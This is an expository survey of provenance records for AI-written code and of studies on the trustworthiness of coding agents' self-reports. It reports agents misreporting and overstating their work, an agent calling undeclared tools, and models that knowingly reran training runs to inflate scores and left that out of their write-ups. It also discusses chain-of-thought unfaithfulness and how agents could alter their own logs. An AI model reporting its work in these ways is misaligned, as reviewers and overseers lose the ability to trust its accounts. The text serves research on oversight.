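In late November 2026, the specification was still at version 0.1.0 and open for comment. Its formal schema also had a small error, allowing only two-part version numbers such as 1.0, so a strict checker would reject the specification's own examples. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) names Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the specification's initial supporters. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* reports early signs of adoption in the coding agents Cline and OpenCode and in Git AI, a tool that tracks AI-written lines.

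### Line ranges after a rebase

The line numbers in a record are correct only for the commit that the record names. To look up a line, a reviewer runs the version control system's "blame" command, which finds the commit that last changed the line and can also report the line's number in that commit. The reviewer then opens the record for that commit and looks for a range that includes that number. This works even if ordinary later commits have changed the line's position in the file.

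Developers often rewrite history, however. In a **rebase**, Git replays a commit on top of newer work and gives the copy a new hash. Suppose a colleague has meanwhile added a comment at the top of the toy program. After the rebase, blame returns the new hash, for which there is no record, and both links are lost. If a tool simply attaches the old record to the new commit, the result is worse:

| Line after the rebase | Who wrote it | What the old range, 2 to 3, implies |
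|---|---|---|
| 1. The comment | Colleague | Not covered |
| 2. `price = read_number()` | Developer | AI (wrong) |
| 3. `tax = 0.25 * price` | AI | AI |
| 4. `total = round(price + tax, 2)` | AI | Not covered (missing) |
| 5. `print(total)` | Developer | Not covered |

Jujutsu, another version control system, gives each change an identifier that survives a rebase. With that identifier, a reviewer would find the record after a rebase, but the record's line numbers could still be out of date, as in the table.

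The optional hash of the lines helps here, because a tool can search the file for two consecutive lines with a matching hash and find them at lines 3 and 4. This fails if someone edits either line or a formatting program changes the spacing. Cursor doesn't specify how to handle rebases and merges, and expects different tools to try different solutions. It also lets tools decide how to handle code written by a script that an agent wrote, but suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs.

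### Tracybot

Tracybot, an extension for the code editor VS Code, stores a developer's conversation with an AI agent alongside the code and keeps the links between them up to date after a rebase. Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracybot* that developers often work out a plan with an agent over several messages and then type something like "go ahead". A link to that last prompt alone doesn't explain the code, while a link to the whole session may include unrelated tasks. Tracybot therefore links each AI-written line to a "Tasklet", which consists of the prompt that changed the code, the planning prompts before it and the agent's replies. A developer who clicks on a line sees its latest Tasklet and any earlier ones.

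OpenCode has separate modes for planning and building, so Tracybot can distinguish planning prompts from building prompts. For Claude Code and Codex, it approximates this by including up to five earlier prompts that changed no files. This would miss a decision made six prompts earlier and could include an unrelated question.

Tracybot separates the agent's changes from the developer's by saving a hidden snapshot of the files before and after each of the agent's edits. When the developer commits, Tracybot links the snapshots to the commit in an attached note. If the developer later rebases or amends the commit, Git runs a small program that attaches a note to the new version. That program runs on the developer's computer, so a commit that a hosting site creates by combining several others would presumably need separate handling.

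When a developer edits code that the agent wrote, Tracybot scores how similar the old and new text are and continues to attribute the code to the agent if the score is above 0.75. The score measures wording, not meaning, so if a developer reformats a long block and changes one number in it, Tracybot may attribute the new number to the agent.

The evaluation measured opinions of the design. Seven people discussed a demonstration, and 24 others, 19 of whom had no more than two years of professional experience, answered a survey about screenshots. In the survey, 21 of the 24 rated Tasklets at least 4 out of 6 for clearly representing what the developer wanted. In four of five examples, more than 83% agreed with Tracybot's attribution of the code. But none of the participants used the tool, so the results do not establish that it helps anyone understand a change or find a mistake.

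### TraceCoder

TraceCoder is a coding agent that keeps its own history, whereas Tracybot watches existing agents. It writes a program, has a model write tests, and repairs the program when a test fails. Each repair adds the test, the error text and the model's explanation to the history of every snippet it changed (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, *TraceCoder*, 2026). A reviewer can then ask why a line exists and find the test that prompted it.

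TraceCoder identifies snippets by alphabetically ordered keys instead of line numbers. If two neighbouring snippets have the keys `J` and `V`, a new snippet between them gets `P`, which is halfway, and the other two keep their keys. With line numbers, inserting a snippet would renumber everything below it. When a repair changes a snippet, TraceCoder keeps the old version in its database and links the new one to it.

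With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the history was 5.57 times as long as the code because the model wrote long explanations. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was only 22% to 28% as long as the code. The databases averaged 47 kilobytes, so storage is not an obstacle for programs of this size, but a reviewer would have a lot to read.

Alssadi and colleagues tested TraceCoder on 30 small tasks, each a single Python file. Only 20.7% of snippets had any repair history with Gemini, and 30% with another pair of models. The rest came from the first draft, so their only source is the task description. The paper assumes that the model got these snippets right the first time, but some may not have been checked by any test. Some tests were also wrong. One expected a program to print 0 when it should have printed nothing, so a change can be correctly linked to a failed test and still be unnecessary. The experiments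 measured how much history accumulated but not whether it helped a reviewer.

### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV vocabulary so that one record can cover both an agent and the ordinary programs around it. It adds types for AI agents, tool executions, prompts, responses and model calls, including settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. A programmer marks each tool and wraps the connection to the model, and the software then captures the inputs and outputs automatically.

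One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For every layer, sensors send data to a physics simulation, another program scores the possible control settings, and an agent chooses one. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, an engineer can trace it back to the scores, the prompt and the model's response, then forward to later layers. Each choice is an input to the next, so the forward trace reaches every later layer, including any that the mistake did not affect.

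Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They demonstrated five such queries on a workflow that imitated the printing system, whose live connection to the sensors was still under development. This shows that the record can answer the queries, but not how reliably engineers would find errors with it or how much recording would slow a larger system.

### Who writes the record

A detailed record is of little use if the agent can leave things out of it. There are three main places where a record can be made, and they differ in what can go wrong:

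| Who or what writes the record | What it can capture | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own description of what it did and why | The agent can omit or invent steps |
| The software that runs the agent's tools | Every tool call and result | The agent may be able to alter the log, and one call can have many effects |
| A system outside the agent's control | Changes to files, network traffic or calls that pass through it | It misses anything that does not pass through it |

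Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a failure that a reader of the agent's messages would miss. An agent with a declared set of weather tools receives an unrelated request and politely refuses it, but its tool-call log shows that it called undeclared tools before refusing.

A single record can combine sources. In TraceCoder's history, the error text comes directly from the software that ran the test and is evidence of what happened, while the explanation next to it is the model's account. Tracybot takes prompts from the agent's transcript but determines the changed lines from snapshots, so a mistake in the transcript would not alter the list of lines.

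Logs from the tool software can also be incomplete or altered. If an agent runs a script that changes 100 files, the log may contain only one call with the script's name. If the agent can run any command on the machine that stores the log, it may be able to edit the log. Sending each entry to another machine immediately would prevent the agent from changing it later.

### Signed conversations

The format Birkholz and colleagues propose includes a digital signature, so a reviewer can detect changes made after signing. It also has an optional field for the tool that wrote the record, separate from the field for the agent that held the conversation. If both fields contain the same program, the reviewer knows the agent kept its own log.

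The draft claims much less than slides for a meeting of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, which promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". A valid signature shows who produced the record, but not that its contents are true, and it cannot reveal changes made before signing. An agent that controls its own recording can still omit or falsify entries. As with the build attestations in the previous section, trusting the record requires trusting whoever holds the signing key.

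The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless someone renews it. The second version, dated 31 August 2026, notes that the part linking conversations to lines of code still has not been tested on real sessions. Birkholz and colleagues also note that prompts and tool results can contain passwords or personal data, yet they recommend keeping records for at least 12 months. Some model providers encrypt the model's reasoning, so an auditor cannot read it without the provider's help.

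### Hardware-attested TRACE records

In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a specification from the security company OPAQUE that AMD, Intel and Microsoft helped to develop. TRACE is meant to provide evidence of which software an agent ran on and which rules were in force. It is unrelated to Agent Trace and does not link lines of code to anything.

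TRACE relies on processors that can run a program in protected memory, which even the machine's owner cannot read. The processor calculates a hash of the software it loads there and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. A verifier can compare this hash with that of the approved software. If they match, and the approved software logs tool calls properly, the verifier has good reason to believe the log without trusting the agent or the machine's owner.

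The example record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) contains the model's name, a hash of the software, a hash of the policy, and a setting showing that the software enforced the policy. For the three tool calls, it has only their number and a hash of the transcript. To learn what the calls did, a reviewer would have to obtain the transcript, check it against the hash, and read it.

The example also includes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The model is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which companies normally use over a network. A chip cannot measure weights on someone else's machine, so in that case whoever runs the model would have to supply the hash.

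OPAQUE's chief executive told Infosecurity Magazine that TRACE can "prove what [AI agents] actually did" (*Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, 2026). At most, it can do this for actions that pass through the protected software, and only for someone who also has the transcript. A policy may also permit an action that the developer never wanted. If the policy allows the agent to edit `taxcalc.py`, the agent complies whether it sets the tax rate to 25% or 52%.

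The software had almost 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, and the first version was a preview that its developers expected to change.

### Is a prompt a source?

All these records can lead a reviewer back to a prompt, but it is less clear whether the reviewer can then treat the prompt as a programmer treats source code.

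The best reason to keep the prompt is that it expresses what the person wanted. If the code sets a rate to 0.25, a reviewer needs the prompt to tell whether someone asked for 25% or the agent misread the request. The prompt is also short and readable, so a person can judge it. Albu and colleagues compare prompts to requirements, and note that the reasons for a design decision may exist only in the conversation, where other team members cannot see them.

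But a prompt usually leaves much of the program's behaviour undecided. The developer asked for a total in whole cents. For a price of 0.10, the total before rounding is 0.125, which becomes 0.13 if halves round up and 0.12 if they round to the nearest even digit. Both programs do what the prompt asks, but they might charge a customer different amounts. A programming language has rules that determine what `round` does, but no such rules determine what "round the total" means in English. In terms of refinement, the prompt allows both behaviours, so a checker would have to accept either one.

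The same prompt may also produce different code each time, because models usually generate text partly at random, providers replace old models, and the agent's work depends on the files and web pages it reads. A reviewer therefore cannot check a record by running the prompt again and comparing hashes, the way an independent rebuilder checks a program.

This second objection is weaker than it looks. Two compilers produce different machine code from the same program, but the program is still considered a source. In the Djinnlang experiment, two models wrote very different programs, but their shared specification determined the results. Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would have to choose a rounding rule if the prompt didn't specify one.

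Prompts also differ from source code in how people use them afterwards. A programmer who wants to change a program edits the source, compiles it again and discards the old machine code, while developers who work with agents mostly keep the code and write another prompt. After 50 prompts and some editing by hand, no single prompt describes the program, and running all 50 again would probably not reproduce it. The team maintains the code rather than the prompts, so they have to review the code. Monperrus's specification for a coding agent is closer to source code in this respect, because an agent can regenerate the whole program from it.

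Prompts such as "go ahead" raise a different problem, because the agent wrote the plan that the developer approved. If the developer read the plan, it seems fair to count it as part of the source, much as code that a person has reviewed counts under SLSA. Otherwise, the link leads back to text that no person wrote or judged.

It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of the output a prompt determines than whether the whole prompt is a source. In the tax example, the prompt is the source of the number 0.25, and a reviewer can check the number against it. The prompt is also why line 3 rounds the total, but the rule for rounding halves came from the agent or the programming language it used. The reviewer has to treat the code as the source of that rule and decide whether the rule is acceptable. The trajectory may show where the agent made that choice, but if the only evidence is the agent's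 explanation, the reviewer also has to decide whether to believe it.

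## How far an agent's own account can be trusted

Suppose the agent that changed the tax rate ends its session with the message "I ran all the tests and they pass." The software that runs its tools logged one test command, for `test_tax.py`, and the result "12 passed". The log entry is a recorded event. The message is a **self-report**, the agent's own description of what it did and why, and the log supports only part of it. If the project has a second file of tests for rounding, the agent did not run all the tests. If the agent edited line 3 after the test command, it never tested the finished program.

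*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) accepts an agent's claim to have verified its work only if a relevant check ran after the last change to the code. In two sets of 510 runs, 22 and 32 runs failed this test.

### Real events and overstated claims

Agents seldom need to invent anything to give a misleading report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied recorded sessions in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 such claims, and 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The others misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Many rested on something that had really happened:

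| What happened | What the agent reported | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent added four to-do files to the existing six | The number rose from 6 to 14 | There were 10 |
| A code checker examined 236 files and made no fixes | "All clean" | The checker can print this line even when it finds errors |
| 225 tests passed and the agent uploaded its changes | "Done" | The changes went to the wrong repository |
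| A live service passed a health check | The new fix was "deployed and healthy" | The check was of the previous version |
| A plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program | The plugin should start normally | It hung in the real program |

To find out how common this is, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of 435 work reports and compared each claim with the record of the session. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). A typical report contained about six checkable claims, so the share of claims that were unfaithful was much lower. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and their agents may not be typical.

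Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118, of which 22.58% involved an inaccurate self-report. That share grew over time while the overall rate of episodes fell, so agents may have improved faster at other things than at reporting. Because the study relied on developers' objections, it could not count false reports that nobody noticed.

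Admissions of failure seem to be more dependable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they give reviewers a reason to spend more time checking claims of success. Submitting work is an even weaker sign of success than claiming it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which one model submitted a solution in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved the problem in 44%.

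### Descriptions that do not match the code

For many reviewers, the self-report that matters most is the description of a pull request. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Their program gives each request a score made up of three signals, each between 0 and 1:

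s = 0.3a + 0.4b + 0.3c

Here a measures whether the length of the description fits the size of the change, b whether the kinds of file the description mentions changed, and c whether its wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The program flags a request if s is below 0.61. Suppose the description of the tax change mentions new tests, but the diff contains no test files. If b is 0 and the other two signals are 1, s is 0.6, just below the threshold, so the program flags the request.

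The program flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Gong and colleagues also hand-classified 432 requests whose descriptions matched the code only partly or not at all. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it understated the scope of the change. Another 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text. Understatement may be more dangerous for a reviewer who reads selectively, because someone looking for a described change will find that it is missing but won't know to look for one that the description omits.

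The figure of 1.7% is probably too low. The program does not determine whether a claim is true, so it would pass a description that says the code rounds halves up when it actually rounds them to the nearest even digit. Two of the researchers labelled 600 requests by hand and found 42 clear mismatches. The program had flagged only 23 of these (54.8%), and it also raised 8 false alarms, so 74.2% of the requests it flagged were clear mismatches.

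Applying both rates to the whole dataset gives about 2.4%. The program missed 19 mismatches among the roughly 570 requests it did not flag, and assuming the same rate for all unflagged requests gives an estimate of about 4.6% instead. Neither estimate is dependable, because the researchers chose the 600 requests partly by score. Both estimates, like the 1.7%, also count partial mismatches as matches.

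Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the requests flagged for misleading descriptions and 80.0% of the others. Accepted requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge if flagged and 16.0 if not. Copilot accounts for much of the gap in acceptance, so the gap alone doesn't show that a misleading description ruins a request's chances. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and maintainers accepted 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates would be about 62% for flagged requests and 83% for the others.

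Many of Copilot's requests may have been unfinished. In nearly three quarters of its mismatches, Copilot claimed changes it had not made, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer who closes an empty request may not be reacting to its description. The link between mismatch and rejection remained after the researchers controlled for agent, task type and size of change, but an observational study cannot show that the mismatches caused the rejections.

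### Two more favourable studies

Two other studies from January 2026 used the same collection of pull requests and reached conclusions more favorable to agents. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. They used language models to convert each description and each diff into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the two lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people with one model, and 0.83 and 0.78 with another. By this measure, agents describe their changes at least as well as people do.

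The result is compatible with that of Gong and colleagues. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged requests, and maintainers had declined to merge 72% of the requests that Gong and colleagues flagged. Ogenrwot and Businge's method also measures whether two texts are about similar things, not whether one accurately describes the other. "Rounds halves up" and "rounds halves to even" would score almost the same against any diff. Gong and colleagues tried a method of this type on their 600 labelled requests, and only 8.3% of the requests it flagged were clear mismatches.

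*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) reports that agents' messages for single commits matched the code more closely than people's did, with median scores of 0.72 and 0.68. Agents' descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commit messages slightly less closely than people's did, at 0.86 against 0.88. Agents may therefore be worse than people at summarizing several commits together, although the gap is small. A false claim that appears in both the commit message and the description would raise the pull request score.

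All three studies cover agents from December 2024 to July 2025, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. They also cover only claims that the diff can confirm. Checking whether the tests passed, what caused a bug or which version is now running requires the log. Yang and colleagues checked those claims too, and read them one at a time, which probably explains much of the gap between 1.7% and the 37.24% they found.

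### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

An agent can describe its changes accurately and still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose it rounds halves to the nearest even digit and explains that the existing tests require this. The tests may well require it, but the agent might have used Python's `round` function by default, without considering alternatives. The diff and the explanation would be the same either way.

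Stated reasoning is **faithful** if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Researchers mostly study this in the **chain of thought**, the text that a model writes before it answers. Another 2026 paper titled *Position*, which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes one way to test faithfulness. The tester writes a second version of the prompt, changing the factor that was decisive according to the model's reasoning, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. In the rounding example, a tester would alter the tests to expect halves to round up. If the agent read the altered tests and still rounded to even, the tests were probably not its reason.

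A second method is to add an influence to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and an honest account of the reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to experiments that added patterns to the prompt, such as always putting the right answer in the same position. These patterns systematically influenced the models, which never mentioned them.

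Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known version in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and the rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Lie to Me* describes another study in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study tested only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user.

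How far a reviewer can trust a model's written reasoning depends on whether the model needed to write it down. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so its reasoning can easily omit the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 finding that suggests reasoning is less faithful on easier questions, where models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

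Testers can find out whether a particular answer depends on the written reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four standard ways:

- Ask for the answer without the reasoning.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.
- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, which should leave the answer alone.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler.

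If a model gives the same answer when filler replaces its written reasoning, it did not need that text, and a reviewer has little reason to treat the text as an explanation. An agent that works for hours on a difficult bug presumably relies on its notes more than a model answering a quiz question does. Even so, the hint experiments suggest that what an agent discloses in its notes is stronger evidence than what it leaves out. If it writes that it is about to skip a failing test, that is good evidence that it did, but the absence of such a note is only weak evidence that it didn't.

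### Write-ups that left out the awkward parts

An agent can be more candid in its private reasoning than in its report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Both models' write-ups implied success, but Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

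Much of the inflation came from repeating nearly identical training runs many times. Scores vary randomly between runs, so the best of several overstates how good the method is. If the random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points too high on average. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the scores, while Sol's did not mention them.

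The write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely mentioned the existing work that the models had drawn on, as their reasoning showed. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, performed much better because it had already learned about the human method. It searched the starting code for the method's name but did not mention the method in its write-up.

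Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups were not directly untrue. This makes them harder to deal with than a claim like "all tests pass", because a reviewer could confirm every sentence and still come away with the wrong impression. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or just incoherent, but the answer makes little difference to someone deciding whether to use the result.

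### Checking each claim against the log

One remedy is to split a report into separate claims and look for the evidence behind each, as Yang and colleagues' tool FaithDetector does. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the record of the session up to that point and a guide to common types of overstatement. In a test on 2,356 claims, the tool found 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, without the guide, it found 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

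In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the false claim, and the simpler method missed it. FaithDetector also flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The researchers had accepted that claim because the command normally creates the file.

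Language models that check for errors are improving quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well models find errors in research papers that evaluate policies. On papers with one error each, the best models found about 30% of the errors at the start of 2025 and 99% by July 2026.

Some limits will remain even with better models. The test of FaithDetector excluded claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the records, and reviewers will encounter many of these. The tool also checks only what the report contains, so it cannot detect omissions, such as the reruns Sol left out. Rewarding agents for making no false claims could encourage them to omit more. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring overcautious reports as well as overstated ones, and warn that an agent trained against an imperfect checker may learn to evade it.

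The log can also be accurate but prove less than it appears to. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold text back and send it in batches, and a `flush` command sends whatever is waiting. In Django's wrapper for output, this command did not work. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B made the wrapper flush after every write and left the command itself broken. The official test then did the following:

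1. It wrote some text.
2. It called `flush`.
3. It wrote more text.
4. It checked whether a flush had reached the underlying output at any point.

The agent reported that it had fixed the problem, and its log contained a genuine pass from the official test. The test passed because the writes in steps 1 and 3 had each caused a flush. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before step 2 and checked only what the command did, the patch failed. The patch also crashed on outputs that accept text but cannot flush, which had worked before the change.

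### Running the code again

A reviewer who doubts the agent's log can run the code again. The result doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or on whether the log is protected against tampering. Rerunning the tests can show whether they pass now, but not whether the agent ran them before reporting that they passed.

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, a system that checks research papers written by AI agents against the accompanying code. ReAgent first extracts the claims from a paper, finds the code that should support each one, and looks for problems such as a missing method or a dataset fabricated in the code. It then runs the experiments and compares the results with those in the paper. It may repair a file path or a software setting, but it may not change the method.

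Reading the code and running it each catch problems the other misses. A reader can't tell from the code alone whether it ever produced the published numbers. Running it doesn't show whether it uses the published method, since a script that only prints a number the agent typed in will reproduce that number perfectly. Gao's example would also survive a rerun because the official test would pass every time, so somebody has to notice that the test does not isolate the command.

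Often too little material is available to rerun an agent's work. Shen and colleagues could not check 92 of 188 code repositories from AI research agents. The data or trained model was unavailable for 79 of them, and the other 13 lacked either the code or the paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found that 83% released their code but only 38% released their traces and random seeds. Without the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, nobody can repeat the run exactly.

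An exact repeat can also be the wrong test. If an agent ran a useless method ten times and published the best result, repeating that run with the same seed will reproduce the lucky score. Running the method several times with new seeds would reveal the problem, because the average score should fall back to the baseline, but a reviewer then has to do several training runs to check one sentence.

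## What reviewers need to see

Checking one sentence of an agent's report can take several training runs, but most reviewers have only minutes. The material in front of them limits what they can decide in that time, and for a pull request it is usually a diff and its author's description. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft. The main reason they gave for reviewing code was to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than expected. Understanding the change mattered most, and the tools of the time met few of reviewers' needs for understanding it.

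### Seven information needs

Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, collected 900 discussion threads from three open-source projects: OpenStack, Android and Qt. Each thread began with a reviewer's question. The researchers sorted the questions by what the reviewer wanted to know and arrived at seven needs. For the tax change, the questions might be:

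1. Alternative solutions: "Could the program store prices in whole cents instead?"
2. Correct understanding: "So this rounds only the final total?"
3. Rationale: "Why round here and not when printing?"
4. Code context: "Does anything else use `total`?"
5. Necessity: "Do we need to round at all?"
6. Specialised expertise: "Can someone who knows the tax rules look at this?"
7. Splitting: "Should the new rate and the rounding be separate changes?"

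Questions about alternatives were by far the most common, and questions about splitting were the rarest. About 18% of the threads never received a reply. For almost every need, the median wait for a first reply was under seven hours, partly because the projects' developers live in different time zones.

The method misses anything that reviewers looked up themselves. In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) note that reviewers have to search issue trackers, requirements databases, team chats and test reports. Reviewers can also ask colleagues in person. In a company focus group held by Pascarella et al., one developer said that he simply walks over to whoever wrote the code. Reviewers can question an agent too, but each answer is another self-report.

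### What a trajectory can answer

An agent's trajectory already contains some of the information reviewers need, and Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) identified which needs it meets in *Information Needs in Code Review*. They started from the seven needs and added four that recur in studies of AI-written code: verification evidence, impact and completeness, consistency between description and code, and provenance. They consider a need directly met if the trajectory records the information itself, and partly met if it records signals that a reviewer has to interpret.

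| Need | What the trajectory offers | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The agent, the model and the prompt | Directly |
| Verification evidence | The checks run after the last edit, their results and who wrote them | Partly |
| Consistency of description and code | Claims in the final message, to compare with recorded events | Partly |
| Impact and completeness | Whether the agent searched for other uses of the code it changed, and how many it opened | Partly |
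| Alternative solutions | Edits that the agent made and then abandoned | Partly |
| Rationale | The agent's stated reasoning before each edit it kept | Partly |
| Code context | Files it read but did not change, and search results it never opened | Partly |
| Necessity | Whether it saw a failure before its first edit | Partly |
| Splitting | Edits grouped by the goal they served | Partly |
| Specialised expertise | Nothing | Not at all |

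For the remaining need, correct understanding, Estes and colleagues would use the same stated reasoning as for rationale.

The answers marked "partly" vary widely in how much they help a reviewer. The trajectory shows which alternatives the agent tried, but a reviewer may ask about one it never considered, such as storing prices in whole cents. The trajectory is therefore of limited help with questions about alternatives, which are the most common. It is more useful for questions about impact, because the reviewer can see which search results the agent never opened and look there. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that in a large organisation's codebase, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. Even a direct answer means only that the evidence exists, so knowing which model wrote a line does not establish whether the line is right.

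### A summary that cites its steps

Raw trajectories are often too long to read during a review, so Estes and colleagues propose extracting a short summary to go with the diff. Their method has four steps:

1. A program numbers the steps of the trajectory and sorts them into file views, searches, commands, edits, reversals, test runs and the final message.
2. It notes which commands succeeded and which tests failed.
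3. It applies rules to select evidence for each need, and attaches the number of the step that each item came from.
4. A checker confirms that every cited step exists and contains the quoted text, command or file path.

The summary labels the agent's reasons as the agent's own explanation, separate from observed events, and distinguishes the project's own tests from scripts the agent wrote. It leaves out whatever the diff already shows. Someone has to remove passwords and internal addresses from the summary before posting it.

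The checker catches invented quotations but not bad inferences, so a summary could cite a genuine test run and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Fixed rules can check a claim like "tests pass" against the recorded test runs, or "focused fix" against the list of changed files. For claims worded more freely, Estes and colleagues suggest a small language model, which could also make mistakes.

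Nobody has yet tested whether such summaries help reviewers. Estes and colleagues illustrate the method on a single run and plan an experiment in which reviewers see the diff alone, the raw trajectory or the extracted evidence. It will mainly measure how often they approve incorrect changes. A reviewer who rejected everything would score perfectly, so the experiment should also count the correct changes that reviewers reject.

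### When the reviewer is a language model

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of error, with language models as the reviewers. Its main set contains 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues in ten open-source Python projects. Official tests, which the reviewers could not see, showed that 101 attempts were defective, and in 76 of these the patch left out something the issue required. Six smaller or older models had to accept each patch, reject it or say they were uncertain.

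Given only the diff, the models accepted almost every patch. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted all nine incomplete patches in a development set. The full trajectory did not give any of the six models the best balance between catching defective patches and rejecting correct ones. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of incomplete patches with it. A long trajectory contains many plausible steps, and the reviewer still has to work out what is missing.

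Guo and colleagues also tried organised summaries, which listed the changed code, the requirements and possible unchecked gaps. They compared these with summaries that included the official test results. The table shows results for four of the six models on 122 attempts that they had set aside.

| Reviewer | Unchecked summary: defects caught | Unchecked summary: correct patches rejected | With test results: defects caught | With test results: correct patches rejected |
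|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues treat the figures in the right-hand columns as an upper bound, because the same tests decided which patches counted as correct. A model could therefore judge the patches correctly just by accepting the test results. The left-hand columns matter more for designing a summary, because they show that a tidy list of unchecked concerns can lead a reviewer to reject good work along with bad.

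In practice, a new change has no official tests yet. Guo and colleagues therefore had a model write a test for each issue, and used the test only if it failed on the original code. These tests, combined with simple automatic checks and a review by Llama-3.1-8B for unresolved cases, caught 76% of defective patches but rejected 66% of correct ones. Of the patches that passed their generated test, 30% were correct, compared with 26% of all patches, so a pass was very little evidence that a patch was correct.

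### One patch, three kinds of evidence

One of the defective patches concerns the website framework Django. A programmer can write `author__isnull=True` to find records that have no author. The issue asked whether Django should reject values other than `True` and `False` here. GPT-5.4 added a test and a guard with this condition, in which `self.rhs` is the value the programmer supplied:

`self.rhs not in (True, False)`

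The patch looks right, but its guard still accepts 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. Suppose the agent had submitted this patch as a pull request with the description "Reject non-boolean values. All tests pass." The table adds invented trajectory steps to show what each kind of evidence could contribute.

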